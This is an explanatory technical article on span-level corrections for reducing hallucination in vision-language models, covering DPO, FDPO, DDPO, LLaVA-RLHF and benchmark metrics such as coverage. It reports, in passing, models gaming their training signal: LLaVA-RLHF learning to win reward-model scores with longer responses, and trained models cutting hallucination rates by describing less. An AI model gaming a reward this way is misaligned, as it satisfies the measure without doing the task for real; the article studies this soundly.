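# Span-level corrections for reducing hallucination in vision-language models

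## Hallucination, preference training and how both are measured

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text. Such models caption photographs, answer questions about pictures and help read medical scans. They also hallucinate, making statements the image does not support, such as describing an object that is not there or giving a wrong count. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check 146 responses from each of several models and found hallucinations in 45.9% of those from GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of the time, and 61.0% of those from LLaVA-1.5, a popular open model. Both models are now old, but researchers were still testing remedies on LLaVA-1.5 in November 2026.

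In some methods for reducing hallucination, people or AI models mark or rewrite the false spans (runs of consecutive words) in a response, and developers then train the model on the result. The older method uses whole-response comparisons, which record which of two complete responses is better but not where or why. Span-level corrections provide more information per response, so they might reduce hallucination as much with less annotation. Whether they do depends partly on how the training loss uses that information and partly on how one counts hallucinations.

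### How a false phrase enters a true description

The usual vision-language model has three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, a connection module maps those vectors into the space that a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the response. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At step $t$ it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

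$$p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}),$$

where $v$ is the image, $x$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ everything written so far. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

Each token is thus a separate choice, so a model can name six objects correctly and then add a seventh that fits the sentence better than the picture. *Watch Closely* (2025) attributes this error to two causes. The visual encoder can lose local detail, and the words already written can bias the model towards whatever usually follows them. Guo, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*, add noisy training data as a third cause, since much of that data comes from other models and contains their mistakes.

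There is decent evidence that earlier words in a response contribute to hallucination. *Revisit What You See* (2025) describes a test in which models received their own captions, once with the image and once without. On average, the models gave real objects more probability than hallucinated ones with the image, but less without it. *IKOD* (2025) reports that attention to the image declined during a response in all eight models tested, by 53% in InternVL3 and 80% in LLaVA-OneVision. Some of that decline is arithmetic, because attention shares sum to one and each new word takes a share. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that false objects cluster in the middle and later parts of responses.

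Hallucinated objects tend to be plausible for the scene. Yu and colleagues measured how often GPT-4V hallucinated the ten objects most common in living-room photographs. The rate was 8.2% over all images and 19.4% over images of living rooms.

### Three kinds of feedback on one response

Take an invented photograph of a kitchen, in which a woman slices bread at a wooden table, one cat sleeps on the windowsill and a saucepan stands on the stove. A model writes response A:

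> A woman slices bread at a wooden table, with two cats asleep on the windowsill behind her. A kettle stands on the stove.

It contains two errors, the number of cats and the kettle. For a whole-response comparison the annotator needs a second response, B:

> A woman cuts a loaf in a kitchen. One cat sleeps by the window, and a man watches from the doorway.

B mentions a man who isn't in the image, but the annotator prefers it because it has one error and A has two. The resulting label is a single bit that contains nothing about the cats or the kettle, and it favors a response with an invented man. Another annotator might reasonably prefer A for its detail.

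With marked spans, the annotator works on A alone and flags "two cats" and "kettle" as false. This locates the errors but doesn't give the correct words. To make a correction pair, the annotator rewrites the two spans as "one cat" and "saucepan" and leaves every other word unchanged. The corrected copy is the preferred response and the original is the rejected one.

Yu and colleagues argue for corrections by dividing the differences between a preferred and a rejected response into three kinds: the behaviour one wants to teach, superficial habits that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. A and B differ in all three, while the correction pair differs in little except the cat and the saucepan.

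### From a preference to a loss

Most of the systems that learn from such pairs use direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived for text-only models. The derivation starts from an assumed reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good response $y$ is given input $x$ (here the image and the prompt together). A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, turns rewards into the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$:

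$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training should raise the reward without letting the model drift too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have come apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. This problem has an exact solution,

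$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Now put the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\Delta(y)$ for the logarithm of the ratio between its probability for a response and the reference model's:

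$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

This is how much the response's log-probability has changed since training began. Maximizing the likelihood of the recorded preferences then gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

The loss no longer involves a separate reward model. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ equals 0.5, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.47. With $\beta = 0.5$, the setting in RLHF-V, the same shift lowers the loss to 0.08, so further training can reduce it only slightly. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even if the preferred response becomes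 less likely.

The log-probability of a response is a plain sum over its tokens,

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

which means that DPO gives each response one score, in which every token counts equally. The update multiplies all tokens of a pair by the same factor. If B is the preferred response, training pushes up the invented man along with the correct cat, and it pushes down "slices bread at a wooden table" along with the kettle. This is the problem of credit assignment, of deciding which parts of a response receive the reward or penalty. Over enough pairs the accidental pushes should roughly average out, so the price of whole-response comparisons is mostly a price in data.

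A correction pair changes this even when the loss stays the same. The words before the first correction follow identical text in both copies, so their terms cancel. The shared words after it follow slightly different text, so their terms should nearly cancel. Much of the training signal therefore comes from the corrected spans. DDPO, the RLHF-V version of the loss, increases their share further by giving corrected tokens more weight.

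### On-policy and off-policy text

Text is on-policy if the model being trained produced it or would produce it with reasonable probability, and off-policy otherwise. In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" strictly covers only samples from the current model. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, under which a response is on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold. The threshold needs care because any particular sixty-word response has a tiny probability. The paper's measurements use the average log-probability per token instead.

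Responses A and B are on-policy because the model wrote them, while a stranger's caption for the same photograph is probably off-policy. The preferred response in a correction pair falls in between, since most of its words come from the model and a few come from the corrector. The model might well have written "one cat" itself, but perhaps not "a tortoiseshell". DPO can use both on-policy and off-policy text because it trains on a fixed file of pairs, regardless of who wrote them.

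### LLaVA-RLHF, the whole-response baseline

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) made the first well-known attempt to reduce these hallucinations with human preferences. They trained their system, LLaVA-RLHF, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pursues the same objective as DPO but less directly.

They first fine-tuned a LLaVA model on ordinary question-and-answer data. They then took 10,000 conversations held out from that data, sampled new final responses from the model, and paid crowdworkers to compare them in pairs. The instructions told workers to choose the response with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. The 10,000 comparisons cost 3,000 dollars, or 30 cents each.

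Next they trained a reward model on the comparisons. It has the same architecture as LLaVA, except that a final layer converts the output at the last token into a single score for the whole response. In the last stage, the model being trained wrote responses to about 72,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimization raised the expected score, with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. The responses are on-policy because the model being trained writes them. But each response still gets only one score, so credit assignment is no easier than in DPO.

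The reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, and the model in training learned to earn high scores with longer responses. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model extra facts about each image, such as five captions from the COCO photograph collection, and added penalties for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer. In their 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary RLHF, which used the comparisons alone, raised a general helpfulness score from 86.3 to 93.4 but left the score on their hallucination benchmark at 1.8 out of 6. Adding the extra facts and penalties improved it to 2.1.

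LLaVA-RLHF became the baseline for span-level methods, but comparisons with it are hard to interpret. When Yang and colleagues retested the 7-billion-parameter version on AMBER, 46.6% of its responses contained a hallucination, against 34.7% for LLaVA-1.5 of the same size, which had no preference training. However, LLaVA-RLHF was built on an earlier LLaVA, so differences between it and a newer system can reflect the starting model, the algorithm and the other training data as well as the kind of feedback.

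### What the benchmarks count

Almost every paper reports two hallucination rates. The response-level rate is the share of responses that contain at least one hallucination. The mention-level rate is the share of object mentions that are false. Both derive from CHAIR, a metric from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) that compares the objects in a caption with human annotations of the image.

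Object HalBench applies this idea to detailed descriptions. Yu and colleagues' version has 300 COCO images and eight prompts. ChatGPT extracts the objects from each response for comparison with the COCO labels, which cover 80 kinds of object. The benchmark would miss both errors in the kitchen response, because kettles are not among the 80 kinds and the picture does contain a cat, even though the model miscounted.

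AMBER is broader. Wang and colleagues annotated 1,004 images with 337 kinds of object, and a script extracts the nouns from each description without the help of another AI model. It yields four figures:

- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image.
- Cover, the share of annotated objects that the response mentions, which is the usual measure of coverage.
- Hal, the response-level hallucination rate.
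- Cog, the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of things a person might also imagine in the scene.

A separate part of AMBER has 14,216 yes-or-no questions about existence, attributes and relations. In free descriptions, AMBER checks only objects, so it too would miss the second cat.

Per-object and per-response hallucination rates can rank models differently. On the AMBER benchmark in 2023, 4.6% of the objects GPT-4V mentioned were false, against 5.5% for Qwen-VL. Yet 30.7% of GPT-4V's responses contained a false object, against 23.6% of Qwen-VL's. GPT-4V covered 67.1% of the annotated objects and Qwen-VL 49.4%, so each GPT-4V response had more chances to include a false object.

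Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench for LLaVA-RLHF. It has 96 image-question pairs covering eight question types and twelve topics. They chose questions that made one LLaVA model hallucinate. A text-only GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, using a human-written answer and a list of objects in the image. When Sun and colleagues checked this grading on two models, GPT-4 agreed with human judges in 94% of cases. Yu and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations because the written annotations were incomplete, so they used people instead.

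The paper's own benchmark, MHumanEval, takes 50 samples from Object HalBench and all 96 from MMHal-Bench. Human annotators mark the false spans in each response and classify them as errors of object, position, number or another type. MHumanEval is the only one of the four that would reliably catch both errors in the kitchen response, but it has only 146 responses, so a single one changes the rate by 0.7 percentage points.

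### Why coverage belongs beside the hallucination rate

A model can lower its hallucination rate by mentioning fewer objects. Suppose the annotations for the kitchen photograph list seven objects: woman, bread, table, cat, windowsill, stove and saucepan. Response A mentions seven objects, one of them false, so its mention-level hallucination rate is 14% and it covers six of the seven annotated objects. The response "A woman slices bread" has a hallucination rate of 0% but covers only two of the seven.

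Wang and colleagues saw this trade-off when they cut responses off at different lengths, and coverage and hallucination rose together. Sun and colleagues warned that short or evasive answers can score well on MMHal-Bench. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that change how a model picks tokens without retraining it. Hallucination rate and coverage rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.73 on COCO captions and 0.70 on AMBER, a pattern they call risk suppression.

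The best evidence for trained models comes from *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026). Lee examined four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B after preference training and tested how much of their improvement the base model could match simply by stopping earlier. Lee added a constant to the score of the base model's end-of-response token, large enough to lower its coverage to that of the trained model. The results below are for 500 COCO images.

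| Model | False mentions (%) | Coverage (%) | Words per caption | Gain matched by early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (base) | 14.4 | 80.5 | 90 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 93 | 61 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 78 | 77 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75 | 86 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 84 | too small a gain to say |

None of the four gained significantly on F1, a score that combines precision and coverage. The captions stayed fairly long but named fewer kinds of object, so checking length alone would have missed most of this reduction. Naming fewer kinds of object does not explain all of the gains, because at equal coverage RLAIF-V still had 4.3 points fewer false mentions than the base model. A second set of 500 images gave a similar result.

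Systems that train on corrections show the same drop in coverage. In the AMBER figures that Yang and colleagues compiled for LLaVA-1.5-13B, the base model covers 51.9% of annotated objects and hallucinates in 31.8% of responses. The corresponding figures are 46.1% and 25.1% for RLHF-V, 47.3% and 13.4% for HSA-DPO, and 48.3% and 12.8% for OPA-DPO. Not every paper reports both measures; *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) lists CHAIR, Hal and Cog as its AMBER metrics but omits Cover.

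An annotator who replaces "kettle" with "saucepan" shows the model what to say about the stove. Deleting the sentence would count as an equally good fix under any hallucination rate, but it would give the model an example of saying less.

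## M-HalDetect: marking errors without correcting them

Marking errors is less work than correcting them, because an annotator who marks "kettle" as false doesn't have to work out what is really on the stove. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) was the first large attempt to find out how much a model can learn from marks alone. The researchers, who worked at the data-labeling company Scale AI, built M-HalDetect, a set of 16,000 image descriptions in which people had marked the false parts. They used the marks to train a vision-language model directly, with a variant of DPO that needs no pairs, and to train reward models for picking the best of many descriptions.

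### Ten annotators and four labels

The images are 4,000 photographs from COCO's validation set. Gunjal and colleagues avoided the COCO training set because models that had trained on it might reproduce its captions. InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model of the time, generated four descriptions of each image at temperature 1. Temperature sets how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. Of the 16,000 descriptions, 12,800 were for training and 3,200 for testing.

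Ten annotators did the marking, after passing a training course with at least 85% accuracy on example tasks. They could split a sentence into several segments and give each its own label:

- Accurate: the objects exist, and the description of them and their relations fits the image.
- Inaccurate: an object is missing from the image or the description of it is wrong. Implausible interpretation also belongs here.
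- Analysis: subjective comment or interpretation that the image cannot settle, such as a remark about the bustle of city life.
- Unsure: a last resort for segments that fit none of the other three.

Words that an annotator left unmarked counted as accurate. Annotators therefore did not have to label punctuation or stock phrases such as "The image features", but training treats any error they missed as correct text.

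Two authors independently labeled descriptions of the same ten images to measure their agreement. Most of their disagreements were over whether a segment was accurate or analysis, and whether it was accurate or inaccurate. Annotators also differed on how much to mark. If one attribute in a phrase was wrong, some marked only the attribute and others marked the whole phrase. For the kitchen photograph, one person might mark "two" and another "two cats asleep on the windowsill", even though one cat is asleep there.

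### A DPO loss without pairs

M-HalDetect contains no pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so Gunjal and colleagues wrote a loss for single segments, called fine-grained DPO or FDPO. Let $s$ be a segment and $x$ everything that comes before it, meaning the image, the prompt and the description so far. With $\Delta(s)$ as before, but for the segment alone, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta k)\big], \qquad k = \begin{cases} \Delta(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is accurate,} \\ -\Delta(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is inaccurate.} \end{cases}$$

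Training skips segments with other labels. (The printed formula sets $k = -\infty$ for them, which taken literally would make the loss infinite, but the surrounding text makes clear that they are skipped.) Segments don't overlap, so a single pass through the model yields the loss for every segment in a description.

Suppose an annotator labels this invented sentence about the kitchen: "A woman slices bread at a wooden table, with two cats asleep on the windowsill, creating a cozy atmosphere." The annotator marks the part up to "table" as accurate, the part about the cats as inaccurate and the rest as analysis, which the loss ignores. Before training, $\Delta$ is zero for the accurate and inaccurate segments, and each has a loss of 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the bread segment by 1 and lowers that of the cat segment by 2, the losses fall to 0.47 and 0.31 with $\beta = 0.5$,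 the value in the paper. The model is then about a seventh as likely to write the cat segment as it was before training.

FDPO borrows the form of DPO's loss more than its derivation. FDPO scores each segment separately, so there is no second $Z(x)$ term to cancel the first. The loss in effect sets $\log Z(x)$ to zero and measures each segment against the starting model's probability for it. This baseline seems reasonable, but it does not follow from the preference model behind DPO.

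Credit assignment also remains coarse within a segment, where every token gets the same training signal. If the annotator marked the whole phrase about the cats, training lowers the probability of "asleep on the windowsill" along with that of "two".

### Reward models for sentences and segments

The reward models are copies of InstructBLIP in which a classifier replaces the final layer. The classifier takes the model's output at the last token of each sentence or segment and predicts its label. In the sentence-level version, a sentence counts as inaccurate if any of its segments is inaccurate. When analysis was counted as accurate, leaving two labels, the sentence-level model was right in 79.2% of cases and the segment-level model in 83.9%. When analysis was a third label, the figures were 71.4% and 77.2%.

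The segment-level model received the human annotators' segment boundaries, an advantage it would lack in use, and it could not score new text without them. So Gunjal and colleagues used the sentence-level model for best-of-$n$ sampling, in which InstructBLIP writes $n$ descriptions of an image and the reward model selects one. A description's score is the log-probability that a sentence contains no hallucination, averaged over the description's sentences. Because the two-label model gave very high scores to analysis, it favored descriptions full of subjective comment, so they switched to the three-label model.

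Locating false spans was much harder than judging given segments. Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024), also from Scale AI, trained detectors on M-HalDetect to locate the spans themselves in *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*. A predicted span counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the annotator's span. Even with 10,000 annotated descriptions, the detectors reached an F1 of only about 33%, compared with about 82% when the researchers supplied the boundaries. Some of the gap arose because annotators marked details such as punctuation inconsistently.

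A detector built on LLaVA-1.6-13B scored 18.0% on this task after training on 500 annotated descriptions and 31.5% after 10,000. Whitehead and colleagues could replace part of that human annotation with synthetic errors. They had a language model that could not see the image write replacements for correct phrases, and they trained the detector on the results before the human annotations. That raised the score at 500 descriptions to 25.3%. Judging sentences needed less data. One of the reward models in the original work reached an F1 of 73.9% with half of the training data and 74.1% with all of it.

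Locating errors is still difficult. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams tried to find the error spans that human annotators had marked in four languages. The best systems reached an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match.

Marking errors now takes less human work, however. In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) had two AI models, GPT-6.1-sol and Claude 5.0 Opus, independently label the false words in a dataset of about 92,000 responses. The two gave identical labels for 83% of responses, and people reviewed the disagreements in the rest. The instructions were to mark the smallest word that carries the error, which in the kitchen sentence would be "two". Shi and colleagues then trained a detector on these labels, and it reached a word-level F1 of 70%. GPT-6.1-sol scored about the same with no special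 training, though it had an advantage because it was one of the two annotators.

### Human evaluation on 50 images

To compare the methods, Gunjal and colleagues had people label new descriptions of 50 COCO images that were not in M-HalDetect. The score is the share of truthful words, excluding analysis.

| Method | Temperature | Truthful share |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP before training | 0 | 0.71 |
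| FDPO, analysis skipped | 0 | 0.83 |
| FDPO, analysis skipped | 1 | 0.75 |
| FDPO, analysis treated as an error | 0 | 0.70 |
| FDPO, analysis treated as an error | 1 | 0.58 |
| Best of 16 descriptions | – | 0.82 |
| Best of 64 descriptions | – | 0.87 |
| Worst of 64 descriptions | – | 0.53 |

FDPO cut the share of false words by 41%, from 29% to 17%. Best-of-64 sampling cut it by 55%, to 13%, but requires writing and scoring 64 descriptions for each one shown to a user. The reward model also worked on descriptions from models whose output it had not been trained on. With best-of-16 sampling, the truthful share rose from 0.81 to 0.83 for LLaVA and from 0.48 to 0.71 for mPLUG-Owl, another open model.

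Fifty images is a small sample, and the paper gives no margins of error. If we guess that the truthful share of individual descriptions has a standard deviation of about 0.2, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 0.04. FDPO's gain of 0.12 would then probably be real, while its deficit of 0.04 against best-of-64 could be due to chance.

Training that treated analysis (subjective comment) as an error did not improve the truthful share of descriptions at temperature 0, although it should have made them more factual. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that this is because of how responses end. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis and then emits its end-of-response token. If training makes that sentence less likely, the model tends to keep describing and may run out of true things to mention.

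This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't report description lengths, which would be the obvious check. The 0.58 at temperature 1 is also hard to interpret because the paper gives no score for the untrained model at that temperature. Part of the drop from 0.70 could come from random sampling, since the version that skipped analysis also lost 0.08.

Gunjal and colleagues chose a rate per word partly to avoid favoring models that write short descriptions, but a short or vague description can still score perfectly. They noticed that the descriptions in their own results had become "slightly more generic than before" and perhaps less precise, which they took as a hint of overfitting to the training objective. They did not measure coverage, so we can't tell how much of the gain from 0.71 to 0.83 came from describing less of the image.

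The FDPO loss gives a model little reason to be specific. It rewards "an animal rests by the window" and "one cat sleeps on the windowsill" equally, because both are accurate. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method, SCAPO, which addresses this by penalizing any sub-sentence that names no object it can check.

### A mark leaves the right answer open

Yu and colleagues, whose RLHF-V has people rewrite the false spans, raise a more basic objection to the approach. They argue that because "the positive behaviors for hallucinated parts are unknown", the feedback is too incomplete to teach the model the boundary between correct and false statements.

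Suppose, for example, that after "with", the model gives "two" a probability of 0.50, "three" 0.25, "one" 0.20 and all other words combined 0.05. Training on the mark cuts "two" to a seventh of its former probability, or 0.07. If the other 0.43 goes to the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities, "three" rises to 0.47 and "one" to 0.37. The model's most likely count is now three cats, a worse error than two. A correction pair would have raised the probability of "one" directly.

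*Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) makes a similar point about training text-only models to stop producing harmful answers. It notes that bad examples alone don't show which direction leads to good answers, although moving away from the bad ones is an efficient way to stop producing them. That may be enough when any harmless answer is acceptable, but a description of a photograph also has to be accurate.

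Training only on errors can also damage a model's fluency. *EFUF* (Xing, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image, to mark sub-sentences automatically, then trains the vision-language model away from the false ones. It cites earlier work in which such training by itself left a model unable to write coherent sentences, so it adds a loss that reinforces correct sub-sentences and another that reinforces whole responses with high CLIP scores. FDPO is partly protected from this problem because it also reinforces accurate segments, and because its push against an inaccurate segment fades as the segment becomes unlikely, which does not happen with plain gradient ascent on the error.

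M-HalDetect also contains correct versions of some of the errors it marks. Each image has four descriptions, so if one wrongly mentions two cats, another may mention one cat and be labeled accurate. FDPO trains on both, which gives the model some positive examples for the same image. However, a given error may have no correct version in the other descriptions, and any correct version will appear in a different context.

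The best-of-64 sampling results support the same conclusion. The reward model only chose among descriptions that InstructBLIP had written itself, without anyone supplying correct words, yet the truthful share rose from 0.71 to 0.87. Much of the time, then, InstructBLIP could already produce a more truthful description and needed only a signal about which one to prefer. The caveat about vague descriptions applies here too, since a cautious description would also score well with the reward model. The objection to marking errors without correcting them should matter most where the model's second and third guesses are also wrong, as with the cats. Further rounds of marking would help even there, because annotators could mark "three cats" in the next batch. Gunjal and colleagues did only one round, and mention this as a limitation.

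The failed attempt to penalize analysis is the closest the paper comes to direct evidence for the objection. If the authors' explanation is right, training penalized the model's closing comment without showing it what to do instead, so the model added more description, some of it false. A correction could have deleted the comment and ended the response there. But this example concerns how responses end, and it doesn't show that marking a wrong object leads the model to name another wrong object.

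The results for FDPO show that marks can reduce hallucination substantially without corrections, at least by a per-word measure. The two papers give no direct comparison to show whether corrections would have done better with the same annotation effort. Gunjal and colleagues trained InstructBLIP on up to 12,800 marked descriptions and counted false words. Yu and colleagues trained a different model on about 1,400 corrected responses and mostly counted responses with at least one error. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same set of responses, one with marks and the other with corrections that took the same number of hours to make, and report coverage for both.

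## RLHF-V: collecting human corrections and weighting them in the loss

For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues had people rewrite the false spans in about 1,400 responses, which supplies the correct content that marking a span leaves out. They then trained a model on the resulting correction pairs with DDPO, which gives each rewritten token five times the weight of an unchanged one. This weighting has an odd side effect when a correction changes the length of a response, but developers can use the corrections without it.

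### How the annotators corrected responses

The responses came from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model that several of the same researchers had introduced in *Reformulating Vision-Language Foundation Models and Datasets Towards Universal Multimodal Assistants* (2023). Some of the prompts came from UniMM-Chat, a set of conversations about images used to train Muffin. GPT-4 wrote the others, which are differently worded requests for a detailed description of an image.

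An annotator compared each response with its image, rewrote the hallucinated spans to fit the image and left the other words unchanged. After annotation, the responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected spans, or about one for every 24 words. There were about 3,700 corrections in total. The table lists their types, with invented examples for the kitchen photograph.

| Type of error | Share of corrections (%) | Example |
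|---|---|---|
| Object | 41.2 | a kettle on the stove instead of a saucepan |
| Position | 20.3 | a cat under the table instead of on the windowsill |
| Number | 16.5 | two cats instead of one |
| Attribute | 10.0 | a glass table instead of a wooden one |
| Action | 5.3 | a woman buttering bread instead of slicing it |
| Other | 6.8 | – |

Nearly three-fifths of the corrections fix something other than an object. Object HalBench and AMBER's free-description task check only objects, so a model could learn much from these corrections without scoring better on either.

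### Wanted behavior, shallow bias and noise

Yu and colleagues write the difference $Y$ between a preferred and a rejected response as a sum of the three kinds described earlier:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

$Y_p$ stands for the wanted behavior, $Y_s$ for shallow bias (superficial habits that go along with it) and $Y_n$ for linguistic noise (variation in wording). Nobody can measure the three separately, but the bias and the noise cause different problems.

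Noise makes learning slower. In the kitchen example, the difference between "slices bread" in one response and "cuts a loaf" in the other is noise, and which wording is preferred will vary from pair to pair. Suppose the wanted difference has a size of 1 in every pair and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Averaging over $n$ pairs shrinks the noise to $5/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes 100 pairs to bring it down to 0.5. If the noise had a standard deviation of only 1, four pairs would be enough. This is roughly why less noise should mean less annotation, although real training isn't simple averaging.

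Collecting more preference pairs doesn't reduce a bias toward superficial features such as length. If annotators tend to prefer shorter responses because these contain fewer errors, a model can learn to be brief instead of accurate, and it will learn this at least as strongly from 10,000 such pairs as from 100. LLaVA-RLHF had a similar problem when its model learned to earn high scores with longer responses.

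Editing in place should remove most of both, because the original and corrected responses have the same style, nearly the same length, and the same words wherever the annotator made no change. Corrections also spare annotators from having to choose between two long responses. Yu and colleagues note that people often disagree about which is better when each has its own merits and errors.

Corrections do not exclude all shallow bias and noise, though Yu and colleagues write as if they did. Some noise remains inside the spans, since one annotator may write "saucepan" and another "pot". Annotators' habits can also introduce a new shallow bias. If annotators often replace the name of a doubtful object with a vaguer word, the vaguer word is always on the preferred side, and a model can learn vagueness from it. Frequent deletions would similarly make the preferred copies shorter. Because the two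 copies differ so little otherwise, such habits could account for much of what the model learns.

### What plain DPO does with a correction pair

To see where the training signal goes, write $\delta_i$ for the change in the log-probability of a single token since training began:

$$\delta_i = \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

The quantity $\Delta(y)$ in the DPO loss is the sum of these changes over the response. Now suppose that the two responses in a correction pair are identical up to token $k$, where the first edit begins. The gap in the loss is

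$$\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) = \sum_{i \le k}\big(\delta_i^{w} - \delta_i^{l}\big) + \sum_{i>k}\delta_i^{w} - \sum_{i>k}\delta_i^{l}.$$

The two copies are identical up to token $k$, so $\delta_i^{w} = \delta_i^{l}$ for each of these tokens and the first sum is exactly zero. This holds throughout training, so these tokens contribute nothing to the gradient either. In the kitchen pair, "A woman slices bread at a wooden table, with" has no effect on the loss. FDPO, by contrast, would raise the probability of that text if an annotator had marked it as accurate.

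At the first edit, the two copies have different words after identical text. This is where a correction does what a mark cannot. A language model computes a raw score $z$ for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}.$$

The denominator is the same for "one" and "two", so it cancels in the comparison:

$$\log p_{\text{one}} - \log p_{\text{two}} = z_{\text{one}} - z_{\text{two}}.$$

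At this position, the loss therefore pushes the score of "one" up and that of "two" down by the same amount, and it puts no direct pressure on the score of "three". Take the earlier example, in which the model gives "two" a probability of 0.50, "three" 0.25, "one" 0.20 and everything else 0.05. Raising the score of "one" by 1 and lowering that of "two" by 1 changes the probabilities to 0.53 for "one", 0.24 for "three" and 0.18 for "two". The correct count is now the most likely. Training on a mark alone had made "three" the most likely. (In a real model the scores depend on shared parameters, so "three" would move somewhat too.)

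Shared words after the first edit do not cancel exactly, because they follow different text. "Asleep" comes after "one cat" in the preferred copy and after "two cats" in the rejected one, so training can change its log-probability by different amounts in the two copies. If it rises by 0.30 after "one cat" and 0.25 after "two cats", the word adds 0.05 to the gap.

The loss raises the probability of "asleep" in the corrected sentence and lowers it in the mistaken one, although the word is true of the cat in both. These two effects nearly cancel when the edit hardly affects what should come next, as when it corrects the number of cats. They cancel less when the edit changes the subject of the sentence, since the probability of "stands by the gate" differs after "a dog" and after "a statue".

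Much of a typical response lies after the first edit. If errors were spread evenly, a response with 2.65 corrected spans would have about $1/3.65$, or 27%, of its text before the first edit. The other 73% would contain the corrected words and the shared words that cancel only approximately. The share before the first edit may be larger, because Wang and colleagues found that false objects cluster in the middle and later parts of responses.

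### The DDPO score

DDPO replaces the log-probability of a response with a weighted average over its tokens. Yu and colleagues divide the tokens into unchanged ones, $y_u$, and corrected ones, $y_c$. In the preferred response, $y_c$ contains what the annotator wrote, and in the rejected response it contains what the annotator replaced. The score is

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big],$$

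$$N = |y_u| + \gamma\,|y_c|,$$

where $|y_u|$ and $|y_c|$ are the numbers of tokens in each group. The weight $\gamma$ is 5 in RLHF-V. Yu and colleagues include the normalizer $N$ to stop longer responses from getting higher scores. They use this score for both the model in training and the reference model, and put the results into the DPO loss in the usual way.

Suppose 10 of a response's 80 tokens are corrected. In plain DPO every token counts once, so the corrected tokens carry 10/80, or 12.5%, of the weight. In DDPO with a weight of 5 on corrected tokens, $N = 70 + 5 \times 10 = 120$, and they carry 50/120, or 41.7%. A weight of 10 would raise their share to 58.8%.

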